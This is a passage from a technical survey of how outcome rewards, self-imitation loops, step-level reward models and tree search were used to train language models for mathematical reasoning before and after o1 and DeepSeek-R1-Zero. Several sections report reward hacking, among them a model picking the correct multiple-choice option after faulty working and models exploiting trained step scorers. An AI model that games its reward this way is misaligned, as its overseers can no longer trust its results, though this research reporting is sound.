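The imitation loops discard wrong answers, while a policy gradient with a baseline pushes the model away from them. But the baseline leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces the noise. If the noise is about equally large for right and wrong answers, using the pass rate $p$ as the baseline multiplies its variance by $1-p$. At a pass rate of 3%, roughly GPT-J's on GSM8K, the variance barely changes. At LLaMA-33B's 89% on its training questions, it falls by nearly nine-tenths, because most of the kept answers repeat what the model would have written anyway. Discarding wrong answers therefore cannot explain STaR's 10.7%, though it may have hurt the stronger models.

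GPT-f gives some evidence that learning from failures helps, since training on failed goals added about four points. But that training taught the model to rank goals during a search, so part of the gain came from better search at test time. The hybrid method *ReST-RL* (2025) suggests that the two families complement each other. It uses reward-based filtering to choose promising partial solutions, has the model write new continuations from them, and trains on those with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. On coding tests it outscored both plain GRPO and DAPO, a related policy-gradient method.

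Few rounds and stale samples look like a more serious handicap. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers include a check of the work, and that these are right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered mixture exactly, each round doubles the odds that an answer includes checking. After three rounds, 7.5% of the answers do, and the overall pass rate has risen from 20.2% to 21.5%. After ten rounds, 91% do, and the pass rate is 38%. An experimenter who stopped after three rounds would have reported a small gain and missed most of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues ran one round and Singh and colleagues ran three, whereas R1-Zero's training drew fresh samples 650 times.

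The experiments partly support this. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues got much stronger players by updating after every 24,300 moves than by running three rounds of 243,000. On MATH, three rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many samples. Singh and colleagues deliberately used stale samples, because constantly updating a large model and sampling from it again took too much compute. But sampling alone could take very little. For LLaMA-7B, generating 100 answers to every GSM8K training question took ten GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 for pre-training.

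More rounds alone were not enough. STaR ran for dozens of rounds on GSM8K and stalled near 10%. ReST-EM got worse after its first round on APPS, a set of programming problems, while its score on the training problems kept climbing. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, because APPS gave them only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. LLaMA-33B had the same trouble more severely. The number of problems mattered less within a single round, where 1,000 MATH questions already gave a significant gain and 4,000 did slightly worse than 2,000. A small problem set seems to have limited how many rounds were useful, which would have hidden the benefit of running more.

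Weak base models explain STaR's GSM8K result well, since GPT-J began at 3.1% and, even at the end, trained on only about 29% of the questions. They explain ReST-EM's result much less well. PaLM 2-L started at around 36% on MATH and found at least one correct solution to about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems, yet it gained only six points. Yuan and colleagues saw smaller gains for better models on GSM8K, but Singh and colleagues saw slightly larger gains for the larger model on the harder problems of MATH. Both results make sense if better models need harder questions.

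These experiments kept answers short in several ways. STaR and ReST-EM started with prompts containing short worked solutions, and Yuan and colleagues started by training the model to imitate human ones. Keeping only one solution for each list of equations also removes most variation in how answers explain their work, including remarks about checking. In STaR, the model's solution had the same number of calculation steps as the human one a little over half the time, and when the number differed, the model usually took fewer. Without worked examples in the prompt, STaR's rationales drifted from the original style over the rounds. Zelikman and colleagues mostly kept the examples in to prevent this, though they noted that drift might free the model from the limits of its first examples. R1-Zero had no such examples, and its answers grew far longer than its base model's.

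## Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards before o1

Before o1, at least five groups published experiments in which they rewarded a language model for correct results, and four of them used policy gradients. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce, trained a model to write programs that pass unit tests. Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used the largest model of the five. Three more papers followed in the first three months of 2024: *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) from ByteDance, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) from DeepSeek, and *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) from Meta.

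| Work | Starting model | Task | Reward and algorithm | Answers | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | CodeT5, 770 million parameters | APPS | Unit tests; REINFORCE with a critic | Program only, up to 512 tokens | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Uesato and colleagues | DeepMind base model, 70 billion | GSM8K | Answer matching; expert iteration | A few lines of working | 45.7% to 63.6% |
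| Luong and colleagues | CodeLLaMA, 7 billion | GSM8K | Answer matching; PPO | Up to 1,024 tokens | 43.6% to 53.3% |
| Shao and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-Instruct, 7 billion | GSM8K and MATH | Trained reward model; GRPO | Up to 1,024 tokens | GSM8K 82.9% to 88.2%; MATH 46.8% to 51.7% |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | GSM8K | Answer matching; PPO or expert iteration | A few lines of working | 41% to 44% (PPO) or 48% (expert iteration) |

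All the scores are for one answer per problem, but the "before" scores come from different kinds of models. DeepMind's is for a base model prompted with five worked examples. The other four models had already been trained to imitate written solutions, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

### Programs and unit tests

APPS contains 10,000 programming problems from coding websites, half of them for training, with about 21 unit tests each. CodeT5 first learned to imitate correct programs, for up to ten passes over the training set, and then generated its own. Each generated program received a reward of +1 if it passed every test, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile.

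Le and colleagues used Williams's update rule with a baseline, which was the reward of the program the model writes when it always takes the most probable token. A failed program could still be reinforced if the baseline program had earned a lower reward. A smaller second network, the critic, learned to predict the test result and set each token's weight in the update.

All this raised the score on the 5,000 test problems from 2.00% to 2.20%, or ten more problems. The researchers' main result of 2.69% also depends on a procedure that revises programs at answer time. Adding a next-token prediction stage to CodeT5's pre-training had raised the score more, from 1.56% to 2.00%. When the researchers trained on the reward alone, without continuing to imitate correct programs, the score fell to 1.64%.

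CodeT5 wrote its programs without a chain of thought, so the reward had no reasoning to improve. It was also a very weak model. If the training problems were about as hard for it as the test problems, most differences in reward were between kinds of failure. After training, fewer of its programs failed to compile and more crashed, which is roughly what we would expect when a crash gets 0.4 more reward than a failure to compile.

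Stronger coding models did much better. Havrilla and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Shen and colleagues in which StarCoder, an open coding model, went from about 30% to about 60% after one round of expert iteration.

### Seventy billion parameters in 2022

Uesato and colleagues ran much the same loop as STaR on a model more than ten times as large. The model wrote 96 solutions to each of 7,118 GSM8K training problems, and the loop ran for five rounds. Apart from the five worked examples in its first prompt, this version of the model received no human solutions.

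Its score rose from 45.7% to 63.6% with one answer per problem, and from 58.6% to 76.2% with voting over 96. Training the same base model on the human solutions in GSM8K gave 58.9% and 77.7%. So a reward for the final number alone did about as well as thousands of written solutions. STaR had got only 10.7% out of GPT-J on the same test, and most of that difference presumably comes from the base model. (DeepMind's team picked the best of the five rounds by its score on the test questions, which flatters the result a little.)

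In 2022, DeepMind sampled about 3.4 million answers (five rounds of 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems), more than half as many as the roughly 5.3 million in R1-Zero's whole run. However, DeepMind's answers were far shorter, and all its questions were school word problems.

The researchers mainly asked whether a model rewarded for right answers also reasons correctly. They had human annotators check solutions with correct answers for mistakes. With outcome rewards, 19.8% of those solutions contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% for the model trained to imitate human solutions. In one example, the model counted a man's face masks correctly after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". These error rates are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators must find a mistake in a solution, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Still, a reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded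 that outcome rewards raised scores easily but taught reasoning poorly.

Uesato and colleagues did not train on anything harder than GSM8K. They tested their best model on the pre-algebra problems in MATH, leaving out questions with diagrams, and it got about 35% right by voting among its sampled answers. A pass rate near that level gives a policy gradient plenty of correct samples to learn from, and MATH's 7,500 training problems had been public for more than a year. Singh and colleagues ran a similar training loop on MATH with PaLM 2 about a year later, but only for three rounds.

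### PPO and GRPO in early 2024

ReFT based its reward on whether the final answer matched the correct one and used no trained reward model, which makes it one of the closest of the five to R1-Zero's recipe. A right answer earned 1, a wrong number 0.1, and an answer with no number 0. Shao and colleagues list two 2023 projects, WizardMath and Math-Shepherd, that had already used PPO with trained reward models to fine-tune language models for mathematics. Luong and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they described ReFT as the first attempt to apply reinforcement learning to this kind of fine-tuning.

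The model first imitated solutions written by GPT-3.5 for two passes over the training data, and PPO then ran for 300 passes. Besides the gain in ordinary written solutions, CodeLLaMA rose from 63.7% to 75.3% on GSM8K when it wrote its reasoning as a Python program. Galactica-125M, with only 125 million parameters, rose from 23.7% to 29.8% in the same format. So even a small model can make a narrow gain, at least if a better model has supplied solutions to start from.

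On written solutions, CodeLLaMA scored at most 45.1% when trained to imitate only the correct samples, and 53.3% when trained with PPO. Luong and colleagues concluded that learning from wrong answers matters. The results for their other base model, Galactica-6.7B, support this less well, since imitating fresh correct samples reached 47.8% and PPO reached 48.1%.

The reward was easy to exploit on multiple-choice questions. One question asked for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model made an arithmetic error and got 172, which was not among the options, but chose C anyway. C was 198, the right answer, so the faulty solution earned full reward. PPO barely improved Galactica-6.7B's performance on these questions.

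Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, and their training problems were much closer to R1-Zero's. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH and sampled 64 answers to each. One full pass would produce about 9.2 million answers, more than R1-Zero's entire run. Scores on GSM8K and MATH each rose by about five points, and the score on CMATH, a Chinese test outside the training material, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% on MATH, close to GPT-4's 52.9%.

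Most of that 51.7% came from pre-training and fine-tuning. The base model scored 36.2% after extra pre-training on mathematical web pages and code, and fine-tuning on 776,000 examples raised the score to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added the last 4.9 points.

Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K. Expert iteration did slightly better when the model had first been trained to imitate human solutions. Without that training, the two performed about equally: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 5% to 31% with expert iteration and 32% with PPO, and the 13-billion version rose from 3% to 40% and 41%. The larger model started lower than the smaller one, which suggests that the prompt suited neither, so part of these gains probably came from learning the expected format. Extra rewards for intermediate steps made almost no difference.

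### Limited exploration

Two of these groups noticed that reinforcement learning mostly made their models more reliable on problems they could already solve, rather than teaching them to solve new ones. They measured both how often a model is right on its first attempt and how many test problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Havrilla and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 84% of GSM8K problems at least once in 96 tries after imitation alone, and 85% after PPO. Shao and colleagues found that on both GSM8K and MATH, GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote but not the share of problems solved at least once.

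Havrilla and colleagues concluded that their models explored very little beyond what they had learned from pre-training and the written solutions, and argued that new techniques for encouraging exploration would be fundamental to progress in reasoning. Their observation holds up well, but such techniques turned out not to be necessary. R1-Zero's reasoning changed a great deal even though it sampled its answers in the ordinary way. Shao and colleagues came closer when they suggested that one cause might be their choice of questions, which all came from the earlier fine-tuning stage, although they also proposed tree search.

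(Solving a problem at least once in 96 tries is also a blunt measure on a test as easy as GSM8K. A model that already manages 84% by that standard has little room to show that it has learned anything new. The result on MATH is harder to dismiss this way.)

Several features of the training set-ups would have limited exploration. Four of the five models first learned to imitate short solutions or bare programs. ReFT and Havrilla and colleagues' PPO then penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, and training broke down in both without the penalty. When Havrilla and colleagues ran PPO without the imitation stage, higher sampling temperatures often made training collapse, so they had to use a low one, which keeps a model close to its most probable words. A model trained like this will rarely check its own work, so the reward has few chances to reinforce checking. Luong and colleagues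 also had annotators mark down solutions for redundant information, which shows that they valued concision, although they did not use that score in training.

ReFT depended on imitation. *OpenRFT* (2024), published after o1, reports that ReFT does not carry over directly to training data that lacks written reasoning steps. R1-Zero did not need imitation because its base model already wrote usable chains of thought.

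Length limits also mattered, at least in the later experiments. ReFT and DeepSeekMath limited answers to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's average correct answer on MATH was about 1,200 to 1,700 tokens long, assuming three or four characters per token. A model that began to write at that length would have been cut off before giving its answer and received no reward.

### Did the training stop too early?

Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs reached their best score after about 60,000 sampled answers, or only eight per training question. If one answer in a thousand contained some useful checking, the model would have written about sixty such answers by then, too few for their effect to be distinguished from noise. However, the runs seem to have continued for about four times as long without producing a better model, since by the researchers' settings 4,000 training steps correspond to roughly 256,000 answers.

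PPO's best GSM8K test scores were only 44% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 51% for the 13-billion one, so the models could still improve on the test. But on the training questions, ReFT's average reward when the model wrote programs had reached 80–90% by the fortieth of 300 passes. At that level, most samples for a question earn the same reward, which leaves a policy gradient little to learn from. Training on short word problems also does little to encourage long reasoning. More passes over GSM8K probably would not have changed this, but harder questions might have.

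DeepSeekMath is the exception, since it trained on competition problems and got only half of the MATH test right at the end. Eleven months later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the same algorithm and got a very different result. But it also used a model with 671 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, started from the base model instead of a fine-tuned one, replaced the trained reward model with fixed rules, and raised the length limit from 1,024 tokens to 32,768. Because DeepSeek made these changes together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

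Uesato and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the method could have worked earlier. In 2022 they trained a 70-billion-parameter model from final answers alone, using millions of samples, and its GSM8K score rose by 18 points. Nothing in their results suggests that they had reached a limit, and the obvious next step was to give the model harder problems and let it write at greater length.

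DeepSeekMath is the best evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning for reasoning could have worked years earlier. It used competition problems, far more questions than GSM8K has, and a model that started at nearly 47% on MATH, yet the model gained only five points. If the method could have worked earlier, the small gain has to be explained by the short answers, the fine-tuning beforehand, the reward model or the small size of the model. That is quite plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Neither these five groups nor the earlier imitation projects published a long run on hard problems that allowed long answers.

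## Step-by-step reward models and tree search

One likely reason nobody published such a run is that many researchers expected progress to come from elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024, a lot of work on mathematical reasoning went into training a second model to judge solutions, ideally one step at a time, and using its judgments to pick or search for good ones.

### Verifiers that rank finished answers

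In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues argued that language models, which write solutions one token at a time, have no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that goes wrong rarely recovers. Any correction would have to come from outside the model, and this motivated step-by-step reward models and tree search. Their argument was a fair description of the models of 2021, though R1-Zero later learned to go back and repair mistakes within a single answer.

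In "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021), Cobbe et al. fine-tuned a generator on GSM8K for two passes, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution reached the right answer. They stopped at two passes because further training made the generator's solutions too alike. The verifier gave a probability after every token, which is close to scoring steps, although it learned only from final answers. It learned more slowly than a version that judged only whole solutions, but it ended up better.

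"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suggested that verifiers may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the work. Sampling more solutions improved accuracy only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that accuracy fell, because a big enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Reinforcement learning could make this problem worse, because it applies the same selection pressure over millions of samples and also changes the model to produce more of whatever scores well.

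### Human labels for each step

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to write solutions with one step per line. This was only meant to teach the format.
2. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the labelling they stopped at the first mistake.
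3. Another model, also fine-tuned from GPT-4, learned to predict the marks.
4. The researchers retrained this scorer between ten rounds of labelling. Each time they sent people the wrong solutions that it rated most highly, since it had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set. The remaining 500 became the MATH-500 test set.

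A solution's score is the probability that all of its $K$ steps are right, calculated as the product of the probabilities $p_i$ for the individual steps:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i$$

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.05, the score falls to 0.04. The team sampled many solutions to each problem and submitted the one with the highest score. They compared this method with a verifier trained only on final answers and with a majority vote.

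| Test | Samples per problem | Step scorer | Outcome-trained verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| Recent science and mathematics exams, all | 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| of which AMC 10 and 12 (school contests) | 100 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| of which AP Calculus | 100 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |

The two scorers learned from different data, so the type of label may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models, using the large step scorer in place of human labellers and training every scorer on the same solutions. Scorers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

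They attribute this to credit assignment. On a hard problem, most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so the scorer learns very little from another solution marked wrong. A step label shows where the first error is. They also thought the method was safer, because it favours reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. Uesato and colleagues had already made that worry concrete by finding that right answers often rested on faulty steps. Safer methods usually reduce performance somewhat, but this one seemed to improve it.

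All these results measure how well a scorer picks among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues wrote that training the generator with reinforcement learning was a natural next step, but they deliberately left it out. Their outcome-trained verifier learned from 100 solutions per problem. If it covered all 12,000 problems, that is about 1.2 million GPT-4 solutions with checked answers, compared with about 5.3 million in R1-Zero's entire run. So by May 2023 OpenAI had sampled and graded GPT-4's answers on a scale not far below R1-Zero's, and had used them to train the verifier.

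Some of the problems were also at a useful level of difficulty for reinforcement learning. The step scorer regularly found correct answers to problems the generator solved only a few percent of the time. At a 3% pass rate, sixteen samples include at least one correct answer about 39% of the time, so a policy gradient would have had correct answers to reinforce.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, describes training a model by rewarding each correct step. This description is easy to misread, because the model that wrote the solutions never received those rewards.

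### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. Several of the researchers worked at DeepSeek. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution $N$ times from that point and compared the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. They tried two labels:

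$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two of eight continuations are right, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The two labels worked about equally well, and the team used the hard label with eight continuations to label about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

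On 160 hand-checked GSM8K steps, the hard label, which marks a step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, was correct 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. Each extra continuation gives a wrong step another chance to be marked good. If the model reaches the right answer from a wrong step in 10% of its continuations, four continuations mislabel the step as good 34% of the time, and eight do so 57% of the time. Hard problems produce the opposite error. If a step is right but the model can finish the problem only 5% of the time, eight continuations all fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled bad. Automatic step labels therefore don't overcome the limits of a weak base model, because they depend on the same pass rate as an outcome reward.

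*Math-Shepherd* also used the scorer for training, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* had not done. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, an open model that they had already fine-tuned on mathematics, a PPO reward after every step:

| Further training for Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, rewards from an outcome-trained verifier | 81.8% | 31.3% |
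| PPO, rewards from the step scorer | 84.1% | 33.0% |

On MATH the step scorer beat the outcome-trained verifier by 1.7 points, a small gain for a method that had to label every step of hundreds of thousands of solutions, though the models were small and the researchers limited sequences to 512 tokens. The table doesn't include the most relevant comparison, a model rewarded for matching known answers, as in R1-Zero's training. The training questions had known answers, but the researchers took their outcome reward from a trained model that could be wrong.

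Two other results suggest that a scorer is tied to the model it learned from. Before PPO, picking Mistral-7B's answers by step score beat a majority vote on MATH-500, by 37.3% to 35.1%. After PPO the vote won, by 42.3% to 41.1%, and the researchers' explanation was that the scorer was no longer good enough for the stronger model. Also, a scorer trained on PRM800K did worse for their Llama-based models than one trained on automatic labels, probably because people had labelled GPT-4's solutions and not Llama's. (The automatic dataset was also four times larger.)

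Step scorers remained very good at picking answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a form of tree search that produced 1.5 million step labels without human work. Using a scorer trained on those labels to weight votes among sampled answers raised Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500.

### Tree search on text

A scorer that can judge a half-finished solution can also decide which half-finished solutions are worth continuing. As *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recounts, Tree of Thoughts explored alternative reasoning steps in 2023 with simple search orders and could backtrack from bad ones. Reasoning-via-Planning brought in Monte Carlo tree search the same year. In the tree, each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. The search repeats four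 operations:

1. Choose. Starting from the question, move down the tree, each time taking the step $s$ with the highest value of $\bar{r}(s) + c\sqrt{\ln N_{\text{parent}} / N(s)}$. Here $\bar{r}(s)$ is the average reward of the attempts that went through the step, $N(s)$ is the number of those attempts, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number that reached the point before it, and $c$ sets how much to favour neglected steps.
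2. Extend. The language model proposes several ways to continue.
3. Evaluate. Either the model finishes the solution and a program checks the answer, or a trained scorer estimates how promising the partial solution is.
4. Back up. Add the result to the average for every step on the path.

Suppose one step has led to a right answer in six of ten attempts and another in one of two, and $c$ is 1.4. The formula gives about 1.30 for the first step and 2.06 for the second, so the search tries the second step next, although its average is lower.

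During training, the answer key can evaluate solutions, much as the final result does in a game of Hex. A new question has no answer key, so the search needs a substitute. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the system rStar (2024) gives a second model part of each solution and rewards the solution if that model completes it to the same answer. It doesn't score partial solutions, because small models judge them badly.

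Its successor, rStar-Math, published by Guan and colleagues in January 2025, is the strongest evidence for tree search. Each step contains an explanation and Python code, which is run to check the step. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the researchers started from 747,000 problems and ran four rounds, each improving both the model that writes the steps and the model that scores them. The final 7-billion-parameter system solved 90.0% of MATH, outperforming o1-preview, and 53.3% of AIME, or eight of fifteen questions.

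*DeepSeek-R1* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, led to a score of 22.3% on AIME 2024. rStar-Math scored much higher, which suggests that search was a good way to get more out of a small model. However, the two starting models may have differed, and rStar-Math searches over many partial solutions while DeepSeek's model writes one answer. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers scored 55.5% with a single answer and no search. So once a strong reasoning model existed, training a small model to imitate it was at least as effective as building the search.

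### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* briefly describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped. It gives no scores for either and cautions that these failures do not prove the approaches can't work.

The first objection to process reward models in the DeepSeek-R1 paper is that a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* avoided this problem by training the generator to put one step on each line. That works for short, tidy solutions but poorly for R1-Zero's long, wandering answers. Multiplying the step scores together causes another problem. If the scorer correctly gives a mistake a low score, the whole solution scores near zero, even if a later step fixes the mistake. Used as a reward, this rule would have discouraged the self-correction that R1-Zero learned.

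The second objection is that it's hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. The third is the familiar problem that the model learns to exploit a trained scorer. The 400-sample limit from 2021 and Mistral-7B's results after PPO are milder versions of this. Retraining the scorer also takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek agrees that step scorers are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found the advantage too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

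DeepSeek modeled its tree search on AlphaGo. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then searched for answers guided by a pre-trained value model, which scores partial solutions. It trained both models on what the search found and repeated the process. DeepSeek reports that text allows far more possible continuations than chess, so it limited how many the search could try at each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also reports that the value model, which influences every step of the search, is difficult to train, so repeating the process did not keep improving the models.

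That explanation is plausible, but rStar-Math improved over four rounds with a similar design. Its search attaches code to every step, which may account for the difference because the code can check the step without relying on a learned model. Without DeepSeek's figures, it is impossible to tell how close its attempt came to working.

### The guess that o1 used search

When OpenAI released o1, many people outside the company assumed that it combined step-by-step reward models with tree search. Press reports about a secret OpenAI project called Q* had already encouraged talk of search, and people knew that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, led a team working on search. OpenAI's plot of accuracy against the compute used for answering also looked like what a system with an adjustable amount of search would produce. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed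 that OpenAI had rewarded individual steps during training, and that o1 used a verifier to compare several candidate next steps when answering.

In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published in Interconnects in December 2024, Lambert argued against his earlier guess that o1 used search. He now thought that large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers was enough, and that any "search" took place inside the model's single chain of thought. He suggested that OpenAI could have made its plot of o1's accuracy against test-time compute by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and scoring each group. He also cited his team's Tulu 3 model, which began to write things like "wait, let me check that" when they kept training it on outcome rewards for longer than was useful.

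Lambert kept part of the older view. He still expected OpenAI to use language models to find where a failed solution went wrong and to write a better continuation, which he described as very close in spirit to process rewards. A reader replied that he had believed what OpenAI said in September and had reached the opposite of Lambert's first conclusion. His reasons were that OpenAI called o1 a model and not a system, and that each chain of thought it published was a single line of reasoning.

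A month later, DeepSeek-R1-Zero achieved results like o1's without step rewards or tree search. OpenAI has still not disclosed whether it used either to train o1.

### Whether this was a detour

"Detour" fairly describes the route to R1-Zero. Some people at DeepSeek had built a step scorer in 2023, and the company tried the approach again for R1 but got its result after dropping it. OpenAI collected more than a million step labels, including those it later filtered out, but in that project it did not try the simpler experiment of rewarding GPT-4 for right answers. It is harder to show that the work on step scoring delayed that experiment. Groups at DeepMind, ByteDance and Meta were rewarding models for final answers during the same years, but their gains were small, so nobody had much reason to switch to that method.

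The work also produced methods and data that people still use. Picking answers with a trained scorer gave large gains in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI got o1's best AIME score partly that way. *PROCESSBENCH*, a test of how well models find errors in mathematical reasoning, reports that a scorer simply fine-tuned on PRM800K beat the open step scorers it was compared with. Ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution also beat those open scorers, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o or the best open model. So reasoning training seems to have produced good step checkers as a by-product.

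Researchers kept working on step scoring in 2025 and 2026, but mostly in a supporting role. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) repeats the finding that existing step scorers usually fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) adds verifier-controlled step-level feedback to GRPO, and warns that models learn to exploit step scores used as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programs that check each step against declared rules.

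Step scoring makes most sense where there is no final answer to check, as with a laboratory protocol in biology, which no program can compare with a known number. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a step scorer trained for such protocols. In its test, the scorer found 70% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the sound ones. Its average precision, which measures how well a scorer ranks faulty steps above sound ones, was 84%, compared with 35% for VersaPRM, an existing step scorer.

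## How strong the base model had to be

A policy gradient can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If the base models of 2020 to 2023 almost never solved hard problems, outcome rewards had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, which would largely explain the small gains of those years. Whether this explanation holds depends on how low a model's success rate must be for training to fail, and on whether the older models' rates were that low.

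### The arithmetic of rare successes

If a model's pass rate on a problem is $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With sixteen rollouts per problem, a model has a 1.6% chance of at least one success if its pass rate is 0.1%, 15% if it is 1%, and 81% if it is 10%. It therefore learns nothing from most problems at a pass rate of 0.1%, but learns something from most at 10%. The pass rate a base model needs depends partly on the sampling budget, because more rollouts make a success more likely. An even chance of at least one success takes about seven rollouts at a pass rate of 10%, 69 at 1%, and 690 at 0.1%.

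Rare successes also make for slow learning. Take one problem in isolation, and let a single parameter $\theta$ set the pass rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Following the gradient of the expected reward moves $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the pass rate then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

In this toy model, raising the success rate to 50% takes about 13 units of training from a start of 10%, about 108 from 1%, and about 1,010 from 0.1%. The model exaggerates the difficulty, because real optimisers rescale small gradients and progress on one problem usually helps with similar ones. GRPO also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of sixteen, a single success gets a weight of about +3.9, while four successes get about +1.7 each. This favours rare successes but doesn't help when a group has no successes.

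At very low pass rates, correct answers may also be lucky guesses. A blind guess on AIME is right 0.1% of the time, so a model that scores 0.1% may have guessed every answer it got right. Rewarding those guesses would reinforce the bad reasoning that came before them.

The number of problems a model can learn from depends on how its successes are spread across problems, as well as on its average score. GPT-3 scored 5.2% on MATH. If it had the same chance on every problem, sixteen attempts would produce at least one success 57% of the time, but its pass rate almost certainly varied between problems. If it solved a tenth of the problems 43% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, which also averages 5.2%, only about 23% of the problems would produce any success in sixteen attempts. That is still about 1,750 of the 7,500 training problems in each pass, so GPT-3 would have had something to learn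 from, mainly on the easier problems.

### Starting on easier problems

The obvious reply to the threshold argument is that a model can start training on problems it solves fairly often and then move to harder ones. Polu and colleagues had seen this in formal proofs, where their training loop eventually proved a few inequalities that repeated sampling never did.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open base models on ordinary written mathematics with a version of R1-Zero's recipe. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. From GSM8K and MATH they made three training sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set contained GSM8K and level 1 of MATH, the medium set contained levels 1 to 4 of MATH, and the hard set contained levels 3 to 5.

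Of the ten models, Mistral-7B v0.1 is especially relevant here because the French company Mistral AI released it in 2023, a year before o1. The harder its training set, the worse it did. On the hard set, its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the training collapsed. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, did worst on the easy set, where its answers became shorter.

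Mistral-7B started at 21.2% on GSM8K and 4.2% on MATH-500. If each problem had the average pass rate, eight rollouts would include at least one correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 29% of the time on MATH. The chance would be lower on MATH levels 3 to 5.

Training on easier problems did help Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, raising its GSM8K score from 21.2% to 75.0%. But its MATH score reached only 15.8%, and it solved no AIME questions in a single run either before or after training. The researchers found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its long answers, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit stayed high. As this report uses the terms, Mistral-7B made a narrow gain but no reasoning jump.

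Mistral-7B's gain was narrow, and its prompt had no worked examples, so part of the 54-point rise probably came from learning to answer in a form that the checker could read. In *Math-Shepherd*, Mistral-7B had already scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 28.6% on MATH after imitation alone. The model could evidently do better on MATH than it did after training with outcome rewards.

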